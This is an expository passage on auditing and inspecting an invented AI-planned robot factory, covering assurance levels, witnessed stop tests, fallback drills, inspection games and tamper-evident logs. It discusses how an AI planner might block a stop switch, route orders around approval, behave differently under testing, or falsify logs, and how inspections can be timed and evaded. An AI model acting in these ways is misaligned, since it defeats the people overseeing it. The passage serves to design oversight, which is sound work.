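- **Interviews.** The auditor asks supervisors what they do when 200 requests arrive in an hour. Staff may reveal shortcuts that no document mentions, particularly if their manager isn't in the room.
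- **Live systems.** The auditor sees the software running, reads its permissions and picks entries from the log. This can show that the planner is able to write directly to the production software, whatever the policy says.
- **The AI model.** The auditor tests the planner itself. With "black-box" access, that means giving it inputs and observing its outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine its internal workings.

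A factory that buys its planner may be unable to grant the fourth kind of access, because the vendor holds the model and may be reluctant to expose its trade secrets to every customer's auditor. The factory could make access a condition of the purchase, though the vendor might refuse if the factory is small.

*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes an audit system for highly automated machines. Developers would assess the risks before a machine is used. While running, the machine would keep an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct failures and near misses. Auditors would also check that the machine follows the rules of the place and industry where it operates.

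Falco and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing, with public rules that a company either meets or doesn't. Such rules make it harder for an auditor to be vague, but they suit some claims better than others. "The stop command does not pass through the planner" is either true or false. A rule that supervisors must catch bad orders is harder to write, because someone has to decide how many they must catch. The proposal leaves such details to each industry. It also doesn't say who should pay the auditor, and who paid was part of the problem in Gujarat.

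### Levels of assurance

Auditors should also state how much confidence their report deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Higher levels involve more time and access, and less reliance on what the company says about itself. The levels were not written for factories, but auditors could use something similar at the invented plant.

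| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could establish at the invented plant | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks; black-box tests of one system; selected documents and interviews | In tests, the planner asked for approval before exceeding its limits | A difference between the test version and the one running the plant |
| 2, moderate | Several months; samples of internal records; interviews across departments | The tested planner is the one in use, and the sampled changes had the approvals the log shows | Problems on lines nobody sampled; deliberate concealment |
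| 3, high | Several years; full access to any system or person; continuous monitoring | Nobody loosened the planner's permissions without the auditor learning of it | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Constant checks by separate teams; unannounced inspections; records that reveal tampering | The authority claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

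Audits at the first two levels are better at detecting carelessness than fraud. A customer worried that the plant is badly run could learn a lot from a level 2 audit, but a foreign government worried that it secretly makes military robots would learn much less. Brundage and colleagues connect level 4 with arms control, where each side has to assume that the other might cheat. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 4 might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

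They also describe how an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. The auditor may study the safest system and miss a riskier one, or test a setup that changes a week later. Systems that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. At the invented plant, the planner might always request approval before raising an order by more than 500 units, while the software that orders parts never does. If the production software builds as much as the parts allow, the plant could exceed the limit even though each program passed its own audit.

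To limit these errors, Brundage and colleagues want audit results to lapse when conditions change. The plant's audit might lapse as soon as someone updated the planner or changed its permissions. They also argue that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Both rules would reduce false reassurance, because a buyer could no longer cite an old certificate, or one that didn't mention an area the auditors were not allowed to inspect.

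Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models for developers, and would presumably gain from a larger market for audits. They nevertheless recommend stricter rules on independence, including a ban on audited companies paying their auditors from level 3 upwards. At level 2 they would accept such payment, with safeguards such as disclosing contract terms and limiting how much an auditor depends on one client. Gujarat's experience suggests that safeguards on paper may not be enough, so random repeat checks would be worth adding at level 2 too.

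### Cost and expertise

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. An AI developer worth billions could afford these audits, but a factory with 120 robots might not be able to. Requiring them could push small manufacturers out of business or back to older software.

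Much of the work doesn't have to be repeated at every plant, however. If a vendor sells the same planner to 200 factories, the factories could split the cost of a $1 million audit of the planner, at $5,000 each. Every plant would still need a local inspection, because its own engineers decide what the planner may change and who approves the changes. That inspection would mostly use ordinary industrial skills, such as reading a network plan and comparing a log with what left the loading dock, and its cost might be closer to Gujarat's than to that of an AI developer's audit.

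A lack of experts may limit inspections more than a lack of money. Few people understand both industrial control systems and modern AI, and most of them can earn more by building these systems than by auditing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for specialised work. This can go wrong, as it did in Karachi, where after the fire the owner of the SA8000 standard said that RINA was "solely responsible" for decisions about the factory, while RINA blamed the government for failing to follow up inspections. A lead auditor should at least have to visit the plant and answer for its subcontractors' work.

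AI could do some of the auditing, for example by reading all 3.3 million changes that the invented plant's software makes in a year. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested how much it helps to separate the checker from the builder, which was also an AI. They planted 46 faults in three small pieces of software. A checker that started fresh, without the builder's notes, caught more of them than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. The checker occasionally marked correct behaviour as wrong.

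A planner that judged its own schedules would check only for problems it had thought of, as a builder does when it tests its own code. Sion and April also argue that the builder must not be able to start, configure or shut down the checker, and that the checker should not repair the faults it finds, because it would then be judging its own work. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem at Enron. The experiment was small and involved no machinery, so it is weak evidence of how well an AI auditor would cope with a real plant.

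### Inspectors the plant doesn't hire

Several other groups could check a factory without depending on it for their fees.

| Inspector | Power | Skill | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour inspectorate | Can enter, demand records and order changes | Strong on injuries and machine guards, usually weaker on AI | Protecting workers |
| Insurer | Can raise prices or refuse cover | Good at estimating the cost of accidents | Avoiding claims |
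| Large customer | Can take its business elsewhere | Knows the product, sometimes the process | Reliable supply at a low price |
| Union | Can bargain, complain and, in many countries, strike | Knows what happens on an ordinary shift | Members' safety and jobs |
| Whistleblower | None, except through others | May know exactly what went wrong | Varies, from conscience to a reward |

Labour inspectors have the strongest right to enter. An international convention of 1947, which most countries have ratified, lets them visit workplaces at any hour without notice, but they can't visit often. The American union federation AFL-CIO calculated in 2025 that federal OSHA had enough inspectors to visit each workplace about once every 185 years. Dangerous sites get more attention than that average suggests, but a robot factory with a good injury record would be low on the list, and even lower if it had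 so few workers that injuries were unlikely.

More visits alone wouldn't solve the problem. In the year before the audit experiment began, Gujarat's regulator inspected almost 80 percent of the participating plants, and pollution remained high. The state's High Court had introduced third-party audits because it thought inspections were failing. Inspectors also need a legal reason to ask about human control. An inspector who finds that no person approved last night's schedule may have no rule to enforce unless the schedule endangered someone.

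Insurers have inspected industrial equipment since the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded. An insurer that covers 500 plants can compare them, and it loses money if it misjudges one. Falco and colleagues expect audits to give insurers better data for setting prices. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers. If planning software caused expensive breakdowns, the insurer might insist on a manual fallback. It would have little reason to object if the software ran the plant profitably without human approval, or if the plant began making weapons for a paying customer.

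Large customers often have more influence than a regulator. KiK reportedly bought around 90 percent of what Ali Enterprises made, so it could have demanded open exits within days. But it also wanted cheap clothes, and safer buildings cost money. A customer of the invented plant would probably insist on seeing quality records and might ask who can change its orders. It has less reason to ask about the plant's work for others, and the plant would be right to keep that work confidential, though a foreign government might care about it most.

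Unions can judge better than any visitor whether supervisors have time to read requests. Their members are there at night, and a union can interview them away from the factory, which ECCHR says many private audits fail to do. But a union's interests don't always match those of other outsiders. It might defend an approval step that protects jobs but catches no errors, or keep quiet about a member who approves everything unread. Its account would still be useful to an auditor, who could compare it with the log.

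### Few workers, few witnesses

At Daihatsu, a whistleblower revealed what the company's owner and the regulator had missed. An automated plant has fewer potential whistleblowers. The invented plant has two supervisors on a shift, so if it runs three shifts a day, six people may see most of what its software does. Suppose each person who knows about a serious breach has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. If six know, it is about 26 percent, and if only the two on duty know, it is just under 10 percent.

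These figures are only a rough guide, because people don't decide independently. More than a thousand people worked at Ali Enterprises, and fear of dismissal helped keep what they knew from the auditors. In a smaller group, anonymity is also harder to protect. If only two people were on duty, managers can easily guess who talked. Supervisors may also have to incriminate themselves, since reporting that the plant approves orders without reading them means describing their own work.

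A factory that removes people from the floor loses workers who had no part in a decision but could notice its effects. A forklift driver might wonder why 300 pairs of legs had gone to an unfamiliar customer. A driverless vehicle would record the trip, but someone would have to read the record to learn of it.

Outsiders can still learn some of what happens in an automated factory from people who have worked inside it. Maintenance contractors, the vendor's engineers and lorry drivers all see part of the plant, and most don't depend on its managers for their jobs. A regulator could give them a confidential way to report and protect them from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to insiders who reveal hidden activity, at least for the highest level of assurance. An auditor could also interview people who have recently left the company, since the plant can no longer dismiss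 them.

None of these people monitors the planner continuously. A contractor who visits every two weeks can report a new machine or an unexplained cable, but probably can't report that the planner stopped requesting approval one night between visits.

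## Testing whether people can stop the plant and run it without AI

An inspector can test whether staff can stop the plant, or run it with the AI switched off, by asking them to do it and watching. Documents can't replace this test, because a switch that appears on every wiring diagram may still not work. But a test covers only the conditions in which it takes place, so it matters who chose those conditions.

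### What counts as stopping

A company and an inspector can easily misunderstand each other about stopping, because the word covers at least three different actions.

| Action | What halts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | One machine, or a linked group, usually within seconds | Planning, and work at other stations |
| Controlled shutdown | The whole plant, in a planned order, over minutes or days | Whatever keeps the idle plant safe, such as cooling |
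| Withdrawal of the AI's authority | The AI's instructions | Production, under staff or older software |

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. In a "category 0" stop, the machine loses power at once, according to Schneider Electric. In a "category 1" stop, it uses its power to brake and loses power only when it is still, which can be safer for a heavy arm in mid-swing. Under European Union rules, releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it.

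During a controlled shutdown, the robots might finish the current unit, put down what they are holding and park. This avoids dropped loads and spoiled work, but it is too slow if an arm is about to hit someone.

The most direct test of whether people control an AI planner is to withdraw its authority. The robots can keep working, but only on jobs that staff have already approved or a schedule that staff draw up themselves. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary advice for critical infrastructure recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and suggests that buyers negotiate the right to disable a product's AI features themselves.

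### A witnessed stop test

The sample assurance for the invented plant included a switch that the planning software cannot operate, with which staff cut off its instructions to all 120 robots within 60 seconds. An inspector could test that as follows:

1. The inspector draws a time at random from all the hours the plant runs, including nights and weekends, and tells nobody.
2. On arrival, the inspector notes what each line is making, starts an independent clock and attaches a recorder to the network where the robots receive their instructions.
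3. The inspector asks whichever supervisor is on duty to cut off the planner, and offers no help. If the inspector operated the switch, the test wouldn't show whether the staff know where it is or feel free to use it without phoning a manager.
4. The inspector times two intervals, one from the request to the moment the supervisor operates the switch, and one from then until the last of the planner's instructions reaches a robot. The 60-second limit applies to the second interval, but a supervisor who spends ten minutes looking for a key has failed too.
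5. For the next hour, the inspector watches for new instructions from the planner, which might have another way in or might get its orders through by way of the parts-ordering software.
6. The supervisor reconnects the planner. No machine should start unexpectedly, and orders that piled up during the break should wait until somebody has reviewed them.

The recorder is useful only if the inspector can tell the planner's instructions from everyone else's. CISA advises companies to log AI systems under a separate identity from ordinary machines and users, which would help.

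For an emergency stop, the inspector would measure how long the machine and any dangerous linked equipment kept moving. For a controlled shutdown, the inspector would mainly check whether every machine reached its planned state in the planned order.

A stop that works every time may still depend on the AI. If the plant's switch were a "pause" button on the planner's screen, it would work only as long as the planner responded to it. To rule this out, the inspector can follow the cable from the switch to whatever it disconnects. The inspector can also shut down the planner, send harmless test instructions from a laptop in its place, and have the supervisor use the switch to cut them off. If that succeeds, the switch works without the AI.

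The AI might still be able to block the stop. To test this, a specialist could log in with the planner's permissions and try to disable the switch, reverse the stop or reach the robots by another path. If the specialist fails, that is fairly good evidence that the AI would fail too, though a capable AI might find a way that the specialist missed. A physical switch that disconnects the only cable between the planner and the rest of the plant leaves far fewer possible ways around it than a software setting does.

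The inspector should also cut the power to the switch. In a good design this disconnects the planner, so the AI doesn't stay in control when the switch loses power. Machines that meet the European Union rules should stay safe when disconnected, because losing or regaining a network connection must not make them start unexpectedly or create a hazard.

### How many successful tests are enough

One successful test provides very little evidence about how reliable the switch is. If the switch fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this is 0.05 or less, an inspector who has seen n passes and no failures can rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence, because a switch that unreliable would pass all n tests at most one time in twenty.

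| Failure rate excluded | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed at one test a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | About 7 years |
| 5% or more | 59 | About 15 years |
| 1% or more | 299 | About 75 years |

If the stop switch works in a single test, the inspector can rule out only failure rates of 95 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more takes 59 tests with no failures, or 93 tests if one failure is allowed. If the plant repairs the switch after a failure, the earlier results come from a switch that has since been changed.

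These numbers hold only if the tests sample the conditions in which people might need the switch. Suppose it works except when the planner is rescheduling the entire plant, which happens 5 percent of the time. An inspector who ran 59 tests at random times would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering this, but might have no chance if all the tests were on quiet Tuesday mornings. Repeating a test is even less informative with software, because a program given the same inputs will often do exactly the same thing.

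Pressing the emergency stops on all 120 robots in one afternoon doesn't provide 120 independent results, because the robots may share wiring and software, and a common fault might appear only when the network is busy. An inspector with a limited number of tests should spread them over different shifts, supervisors, products and workloads. After a major update to the planner, earlier tests are weaker evidence that it can't get around the switch.

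### Faults that nobody notices

A rarely used switch can break without anyone noticing. For example, the contacts inside a relay can weld together, so the relay no longer opens when somebody presses the stop button. Engineers therefore calculate an average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function won't work when it is needed.

Suppose dangerous faults that nobody notices arise at a rate of λ per hour, and the plant carries out a full test every T hours. The chance that a fault is present rises from near zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, so it averages about λT/2. This approximation works when λT is small, each test finds every fault, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new.

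If one such fault occurs per million hours and the plant tests every year (8,760 hours), the average failure probability is about 0.0044, or 1 in 230. If the plant tests only every five years, the probability rises to about 0.022, or 1 in 46.

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. exida's *Back to Basics 16 PFDavg* explains that the levels are based on this average probability and differ by a factor of ten. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, according to Design Calculators' *SIL Verification*, so SIL 2 runs from 0.001 to 0.01. The same switch would fall in the SIL 2 range if tested every year and in the SIL 1 range if tested every five years. A company that quotes a level should therefore also say how often it tests. To qualify for a level, a safety function must also meet the standards' requirements for design and software.

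Nobody could confirm such figures by testing one switch. In a worked example in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, which assumes two faults per million hours and yearly tests, about 56 years would pass before the first fault. Engineers instead estimate λ from the failure records of many similar devices. This works for relays and valves, which factories use in huge numbers, but there are no comparable records of AI planners getting around a stop. A design mistake in a stop route is also present from the first day, rather than developing at a steady rate through wear. The formula therefore suits ageing parts, while witnessed tests are better at revealing design errors.

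A plant could also install a second switch in case the first fails. Under Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, with the figures above and yearly tests, the chance that both are broken is about 0.000026 if their faults are independent. If 10 percent of faults disable both, perhaps because the switches share a power supply, the chance is about 0.00046, or 18 times as high.

Incomplete tests leave a similar gap. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve at a plant that shuts down fully only once every four years. With the example's illustrative fault rates, the valve's average failure probability is 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, that probability drops to about 0.015. But even hourly partial tests would not lower it below 0.014, because some faults show up only in a full test. The invented plant would have the same problem if staff tested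 its switch every month but only while the planner was idle.

### Running for 72 hours without AI

A supervisor may hesitate to cut off the planner if nobody knows how to run the plant afterwards. One proposal for testing this, written mainly with chemical plants in mind, asks whether an organisation could operate for 72 hours without AI, in difficult conditions, if it had to start this week. It has several parts:

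- **Triggers.** The plant lists in advance what will make it switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice. The list covers signs that the AI is malfunctioning, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control. It also covers readings close to the point where the safety system would act, and cases where operators or security staff no longer trust the AI.
- **Named authority.** The operator at the controls may switch off the AI without asking anyone. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision.
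- **Time to safe manual control.** The plant sets a target, such as being stable within its limits 30 minutes after losing the AI, and measures whether staff meet it.
- **Return of the AI.** Staff first find out what went wrong. The AI then only gives advice for a while, as people keep running the plant and compare their decisions with its suggestions.

CISA makes some of the same recommendations in more general terms, including setting thresholds for going back to systems without AI and planning how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. It also suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

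The 72-hour proposal describes a hypothetical drill in which operators switch off an AI that has been optimising a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but then realise that it could take much longer. A junior operator has never run it without the AI and has only seen manual operation in training slides. The example illustrates how people might lose manual skill, but it isn't evidence of how quickly that happens.

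The proposal doesn't explain why the period should be 72 hours instead of 24 or 100. One practical advantage of 72 hours is that it covers nine eight-hour shifts, so all six supervisors at the invented plant would have to take part. An eight-hour drill would test only two of them, and managers would be tempted to pick the best two.

Before any drill, the company has to define what counts as running the plant. The invented plant's AI makes 3,000 changes in a shift. To make them all by hand, the two supervisors would each have to make one about every 19 seconds. They would instead have to run a simpler schedule, with larger batches and fewer products, and accept lower output. That may be adequate, but unless the company states a minimum in advance, it can count almost any result as a success.

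The inspector would also have to check that no AI is still in use. Switching off the planner may leave other AI systems sorting alarms or forecasting stock levels, and a supervisor could use a phone to ask a chatbot for a schedule. The company should list every AI system that will be unavailable during the drill, and the inspector should confirm that each one is.

Some plants, such as robot factories, don't need to keep running, so a safe shutdown without the AI may be enough. But a water company can't stop for three days.

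### The chemical plant at Yokkaichi

An AI system ran equipment at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI, announced the trial together with JSR, which then owned the business.

The AI controlled one distillation column, although the announcement's headline refers to "a chemical plant". The column separates out butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves there about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. At that rate, they would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments over the 35 days that the AI did this work. Nobody took over from the AI during that time, and everything the column produced met its specification.

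The companies introduced the AI cautiously, first training it on a simulated plant. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. When the AI took direct control, it had to stay within fixed limits. The plant kept its emergency shutoff devices and its interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and had a plan for AI malfunctions. Operators could turn the AI off at any time.

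In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A stop test that checked only the equipment would have missed this hesitation.

The trial is good evidence that the AI could run the column, but almost no evidence that staff could take over from it, because they never had to. The plant had formally adopted the system by March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023), and it has now been in use for more than four years. Staff told Yokogawa that if anything goes wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, though, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand, because conventional automation had not worked. Operators had plenty of recent practice at this in 2022, but those who have joined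 since may have had very little.

To check whether the operators can still control the column themselves, the plant could switch off the AI for one shift as a drill. The AI aims to keep the liquid in the column within 5 percent of its target level, and the drill would show how close the operators get. All of these accounts come from Yokogawa, which sells the system, or were produced with its support, so a result witnessed by an outsider would be especially useful.

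### Why notice flatters the plant

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that performed well only during tests. In 2015 the company admitted that its software could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the discrepancy. Researchers found it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

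A factory could get a similar result without any special software. Given a week's notice, managers could repair the switch, put their best supervisors on the shift and give the planner an easy schedule. AI systems may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. An inspector with the right to enter unannounced can avoid much of this, but can't be there every day. If the visits are predictable, managers and AI systems can behave well on just those days.

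Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector has only a few visits to spread over a longer period. Researchers have applied them to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. Suppose an inspector has one visit left for the next two months. The plant's operator wants to break a rule during one of those months, for example by letting the planner exceed its limits. The operator gains 1 if the violation goes undetected and loses b if the inspector catches it.

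If the inspector comes this month with probability p, breaking the rule now earns the plant (1 − p) − bp on average. Waiting earns it p, because it can break the rule safely next month only if the inspector came this month. The inspector does best by choosing the p that makes these equal, which is 1/(2 + b). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a general formula, which gives 1/(n + b) for one remaining visit and n months.

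If the penalty equals the gain (b = 1) and the inspector can make only one visit in the year, the chance of a visit is 1 in 13 in the first month. If the inspector still hasn't come, the chance rises to 1 in 3 by the eleventh month, and the visit is certain in the twelfth. The plant can't predict the date, but once the inspector has left, it knows nobody will come back that year. There is an 85 percent chance that the visit comes before the twelfth month, which leaves the plant at least one month with no risk of inspection.

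Von Stengel also considers an inspector who publicly commits to these odds and uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose odds the plant can verify. In that case, the plant obeys the rules until the visits run out and then breaks them. Krieger and Avenhaus likewise conclude in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (2018), a presentation on nuclear inspections, that a fixed number of visits does not deter an operator who knows the number.

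They compare this with a scheme that fixes only the expected number of visits. For example, an inspector could roll a die every month and visit the invented plant on a six. That gives two visits a year on average, and a visit in March doesn't make April any safer for a plant that wants to cheat. But the workload varies, and in about 11 percent of years the inspector wouldn't come at all.

Whether this deters the plant depends on the penalty. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter when breaking the rules has a lower expected gain than following them. With a 1 in 6 chance of a visit, a plant that breaks a rule for one month should expect to lose only if the penalty is more than five times the gain. A longer violation is riskier, but the inspector would still take about six months on average to arrive. *On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time*,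 a study of nuclear facilities in the European Union, looks for schedules that minimize this delay.

Even a surprise visit gives the plant some warning, because the inspector has to get from the gate to the control room. That leaves too little time to train a supervisor, but restoring the planner's proper permissions takes only seconds. Surprise visits therefore test people and equipment better than they test software settings.

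### The cost and danger of testing a live plant

If an hour's stoppage costs the invented plant $20,000, 59 one-hour stops would cost about $1.2 million, and 299 would cost about $6 million. It would be unreasonable for a regulator to require that from a factory with 120 robots.

Most tests could be much cheaper, however. If a supervisor cuts off the planner for an hour while the robots carry on with approved jobs, the plant may lose hardly any output. Inspectors could run many such tests and only a few full stops. They could also learn from interruptions that happen anyway, such as power cuts and software updates, if the plant records how long staff took to respond. Planned shutdowns are useful for full tests of switches and valves, but staff know about them in advance, so inspectors learn less about how people would react to a surprise.

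Tests can also hurt people. A robot that stops suddenly may drop what it is carrying, and chemical plants are especially prone to accidents during shutdown and restart. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of a safety feature, after operators had disabled some of its protections. The safety system should therefore stay on throughout any test, and the supervisor should be able to call off the test. The supervisor should also be able to refuse a time the inspector has drawn, as long as the refusal goes on record and the inspector draws another. If supervisors refuse most of the times drawn, the company can't credibly say that people can stop the plant whenever they need to.

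A fallback drill is riskier than a short stop because people who are out of practice have to run the machines. Staff could begin on a simulator, then run one production line for one shift, and continue only if that went well. Running the whole plant at half its normal output would lose about $720,000 over a 72-hour drill and about $80,000 over an eight-hour one. It might be reasonable to require the long drill once, when the company installs a new planner, and a short one every year after that, with the inspector choosing which supervisors take part.

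## Checking a plant through its records and sensors

A drill shows whether staff can stop the plant on the day of the visit. An inspector needs records to learn whether a supervisor approved last week's orders. The company keeps most of these records and could falsify them, but they can still be good evidence because a single production change leaves traces in several systems, and falsifying all of them consistently is harder than falsifying one.

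### Following one change through the plant

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the planner at the invented plant proposes raising a customer's weekly order by 600 robots. That exceeds the 500-unit limit in the plant's sample assurance, so the supervisor on duty has to approve it first. If she does, the change could leave these records:

| Step | Time | What the record contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
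| Proposal | 2:10:00 | Change number, customer, old and new quantity, software version | AI planner |
| Approval | 2:12:40 | Change number, supervisor's login, decision, copy of what her screen showed | Approval software |
| Command | 2:12:42 | Change number, job, quantity, receiving cell | Production software, and a recorder on the network |
| Machine movement | From 2:30 | Program version, cycles run, motor currents | Machine controllers |
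| Sensor reading | From 2:30 | Robots passing a counter, electricity used | Ideally, a device that the inspector owns |

To test the authority claim, an inspector has to work backward from what the plant did to what the supervisor approved. Starting with the approvals would show whether the plant carried them out, but it would miss any unapproved change. If the counter recorded 600 extra robots, there should be a command for them, and an earlier approval with the same change number and at least the same quantity. An approval at 2:13:10 for a command sent at 2:12:42 would disprove the claim. The inspector could also compare logins with the door records, in case somebody used the supervisor's password while she was at home.

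The change number has to stay with the order at every step, because matching records by time alone works badly. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions of AI coding agents from one developer's computer. When one session read a file that another had written, the typical gap was almost nine days. A search for sessions that began within ten minutes after another ended found only 6 of the 24 pairs that had shared files. Factory orders can also wait days for parts.

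The inspector needs the last two rows of the table because a request isn't proof of a result. Of 3,548 file edits that the agents requested, 40 never took effect, and an inspector who saw only the requests would have counted them as done. The agents also marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, and Khan and Kumar K S found no check between the edit and the completion mark in 186 of them. That second figure is rough because it depends on rules for what counts as a check and comes from one person's work. Still, a factory planner could make the same mistake by recording an order as built because it had sent the command. Zhu and Cai want people to check an AI system's success by evidence "outside the model's own narrative". In a factory, that evidence would come from counters, meters and finished goods.

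To check the information claim, the inspector compares the saved copy of the supervisor's screen with independent measurements from the same minute. If the screen showed 900 battery packs in stock and a scale under the rack had registered 400, the supervisor approved the order on false information. At Milford Haven, a separate flow meter behind the outlet valve could have exposed the wrong reading. The correct figure also has to reach the screen before the decision, because a stock count that arrives at 2:14 cannot inform an approval given at 2:12.

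### Logs that reveal tampering

An inspector who comes in March to check January's orders has to know that nobody rewrote the log in February. A tamper-evident log makes this possible with hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct other data with a matching fingerprint. The log works as follows:

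1. The software calculates the fingerprint of the first entry.
2. It calculates the second fingerprint from the second entry and the first fingerprint together, and continues in this way. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.
3. Every hour, the plant sends the latest fingerprint to the outsider, who stores it. The fingerprint gives away nothing about customers or prices.
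4. When the outsider later reads the log, they recalculate all the fingerprints and compare them with the stored ones.

If somebody changes 600 to 400 in an old entry, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries has the same effect. Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of a log of 42,398, and their software detected it. The software checked about 126,000 entries a second on a laptop, so it could check a year's changes at the invented plant, 3.3 million in all, in under half a minute.

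If the company held the only copy of the log, it could alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints within a minute or so. The fingerprints that an outsider has already stored protect against this. With hourly copies, staff would still have up to an hour to alter the newest entries, about 375 at the plant's average pace. Sending a copy every minute would cost almost nothing more. Outsiders should also compare their copies with one another, since a company could keep one log for its regulator and another for its insurer.

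With a simple chain, the outsider has to read the whole log to check any part of it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the fingerprints in a tree instead. The company can then send only a few fingerprints to prove that an entry is still in the log, or that today's log is a continuation of last month's. Proving that one entry is in a log of 3.3 million would take about 22 fingerprints. The company could therefore show an inspector 100 entries and keep the rest confidential. This also limits accidental leaks, which are a risk with raw logs. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions.

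Crosby and Wallach's method protects only events that the software recorded before it began falsifying the log. If the software writes a false entry, the fingerprints protect that entry just as they would a true one. If a change reaches the machines through an undeclared connection and never enters the log, the fingerprints still match, because they cover only logged events.

Missing records have been a problem with air pollution monitors in the United States, where local governments do much of the monitoring themselves. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to be off on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that seemed to follow this pattern. If monitors are off on the most polluted days, the average will be too low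 even if every recorded reading is accurate.

An inspector could run a similar test at the plant. If the log had to contain a "still running" entry every minute, any outage would be visible, and the inspector could check whether outages tended to coincide with unusually large orders. The test wouldn't catch a change that bypassed a working log. The inspector could find that only by noticing that the counters had registered more robots than the log accounted for.

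### How many entries to check

Software can compare every command with every approval, so an inspector with access to the full log doesn't need to check only a sample of commands. Sampling is useful when a person has to do the checking, for example by watching camera footage or asking a supervisor about a decision. It is also useful when the company won't disclose the whole log.

Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 changes in a shift, or 1 percent, were made without the approval they needed. An inspector who checks n changes at random has a chance of about 1 − 0.99ⁿ of finding at least one of these 30, by the same arithmetic as for repeated stop tests. The table gives exact figures for this case and for rarer breaches.

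| Changes the inspector checks | Chance of finding a breach if 30 skipped approval | If 3 did | If 1 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 96% | 27% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 70% | 33% |

The number of records an inspector needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the log. If 1 percent of a whole year's 3.3 million changes skipped approval, a random sample of 300 would still include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal with little effort that a plant routinely ignores its approval rule, but it is unlikely to find a single secret order. To look for one, an inspector should check every new customer, every very large order and every change to the planner's permissions, and sample only from the rest.

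The company should hand over the latest fingerprint before the inspector announces which entries to check. Otherwise staff could add the missing approvals to just those entries. The inspector also has to draw the sample from all 3,000 changes, because a sample from the 400 that went to supervisors can't include a change that bypassed supervisors.

These odds hold only if the log is complete. If the 30 changes were never logged, the inspector could read all 2,970 remaining entries and find nothing wrong.

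### What continuous monitoring changed elsewhere

The best evidence on whether people behave differently when nobody is measuring comes from air pollution. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored days with unmonitored ones at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

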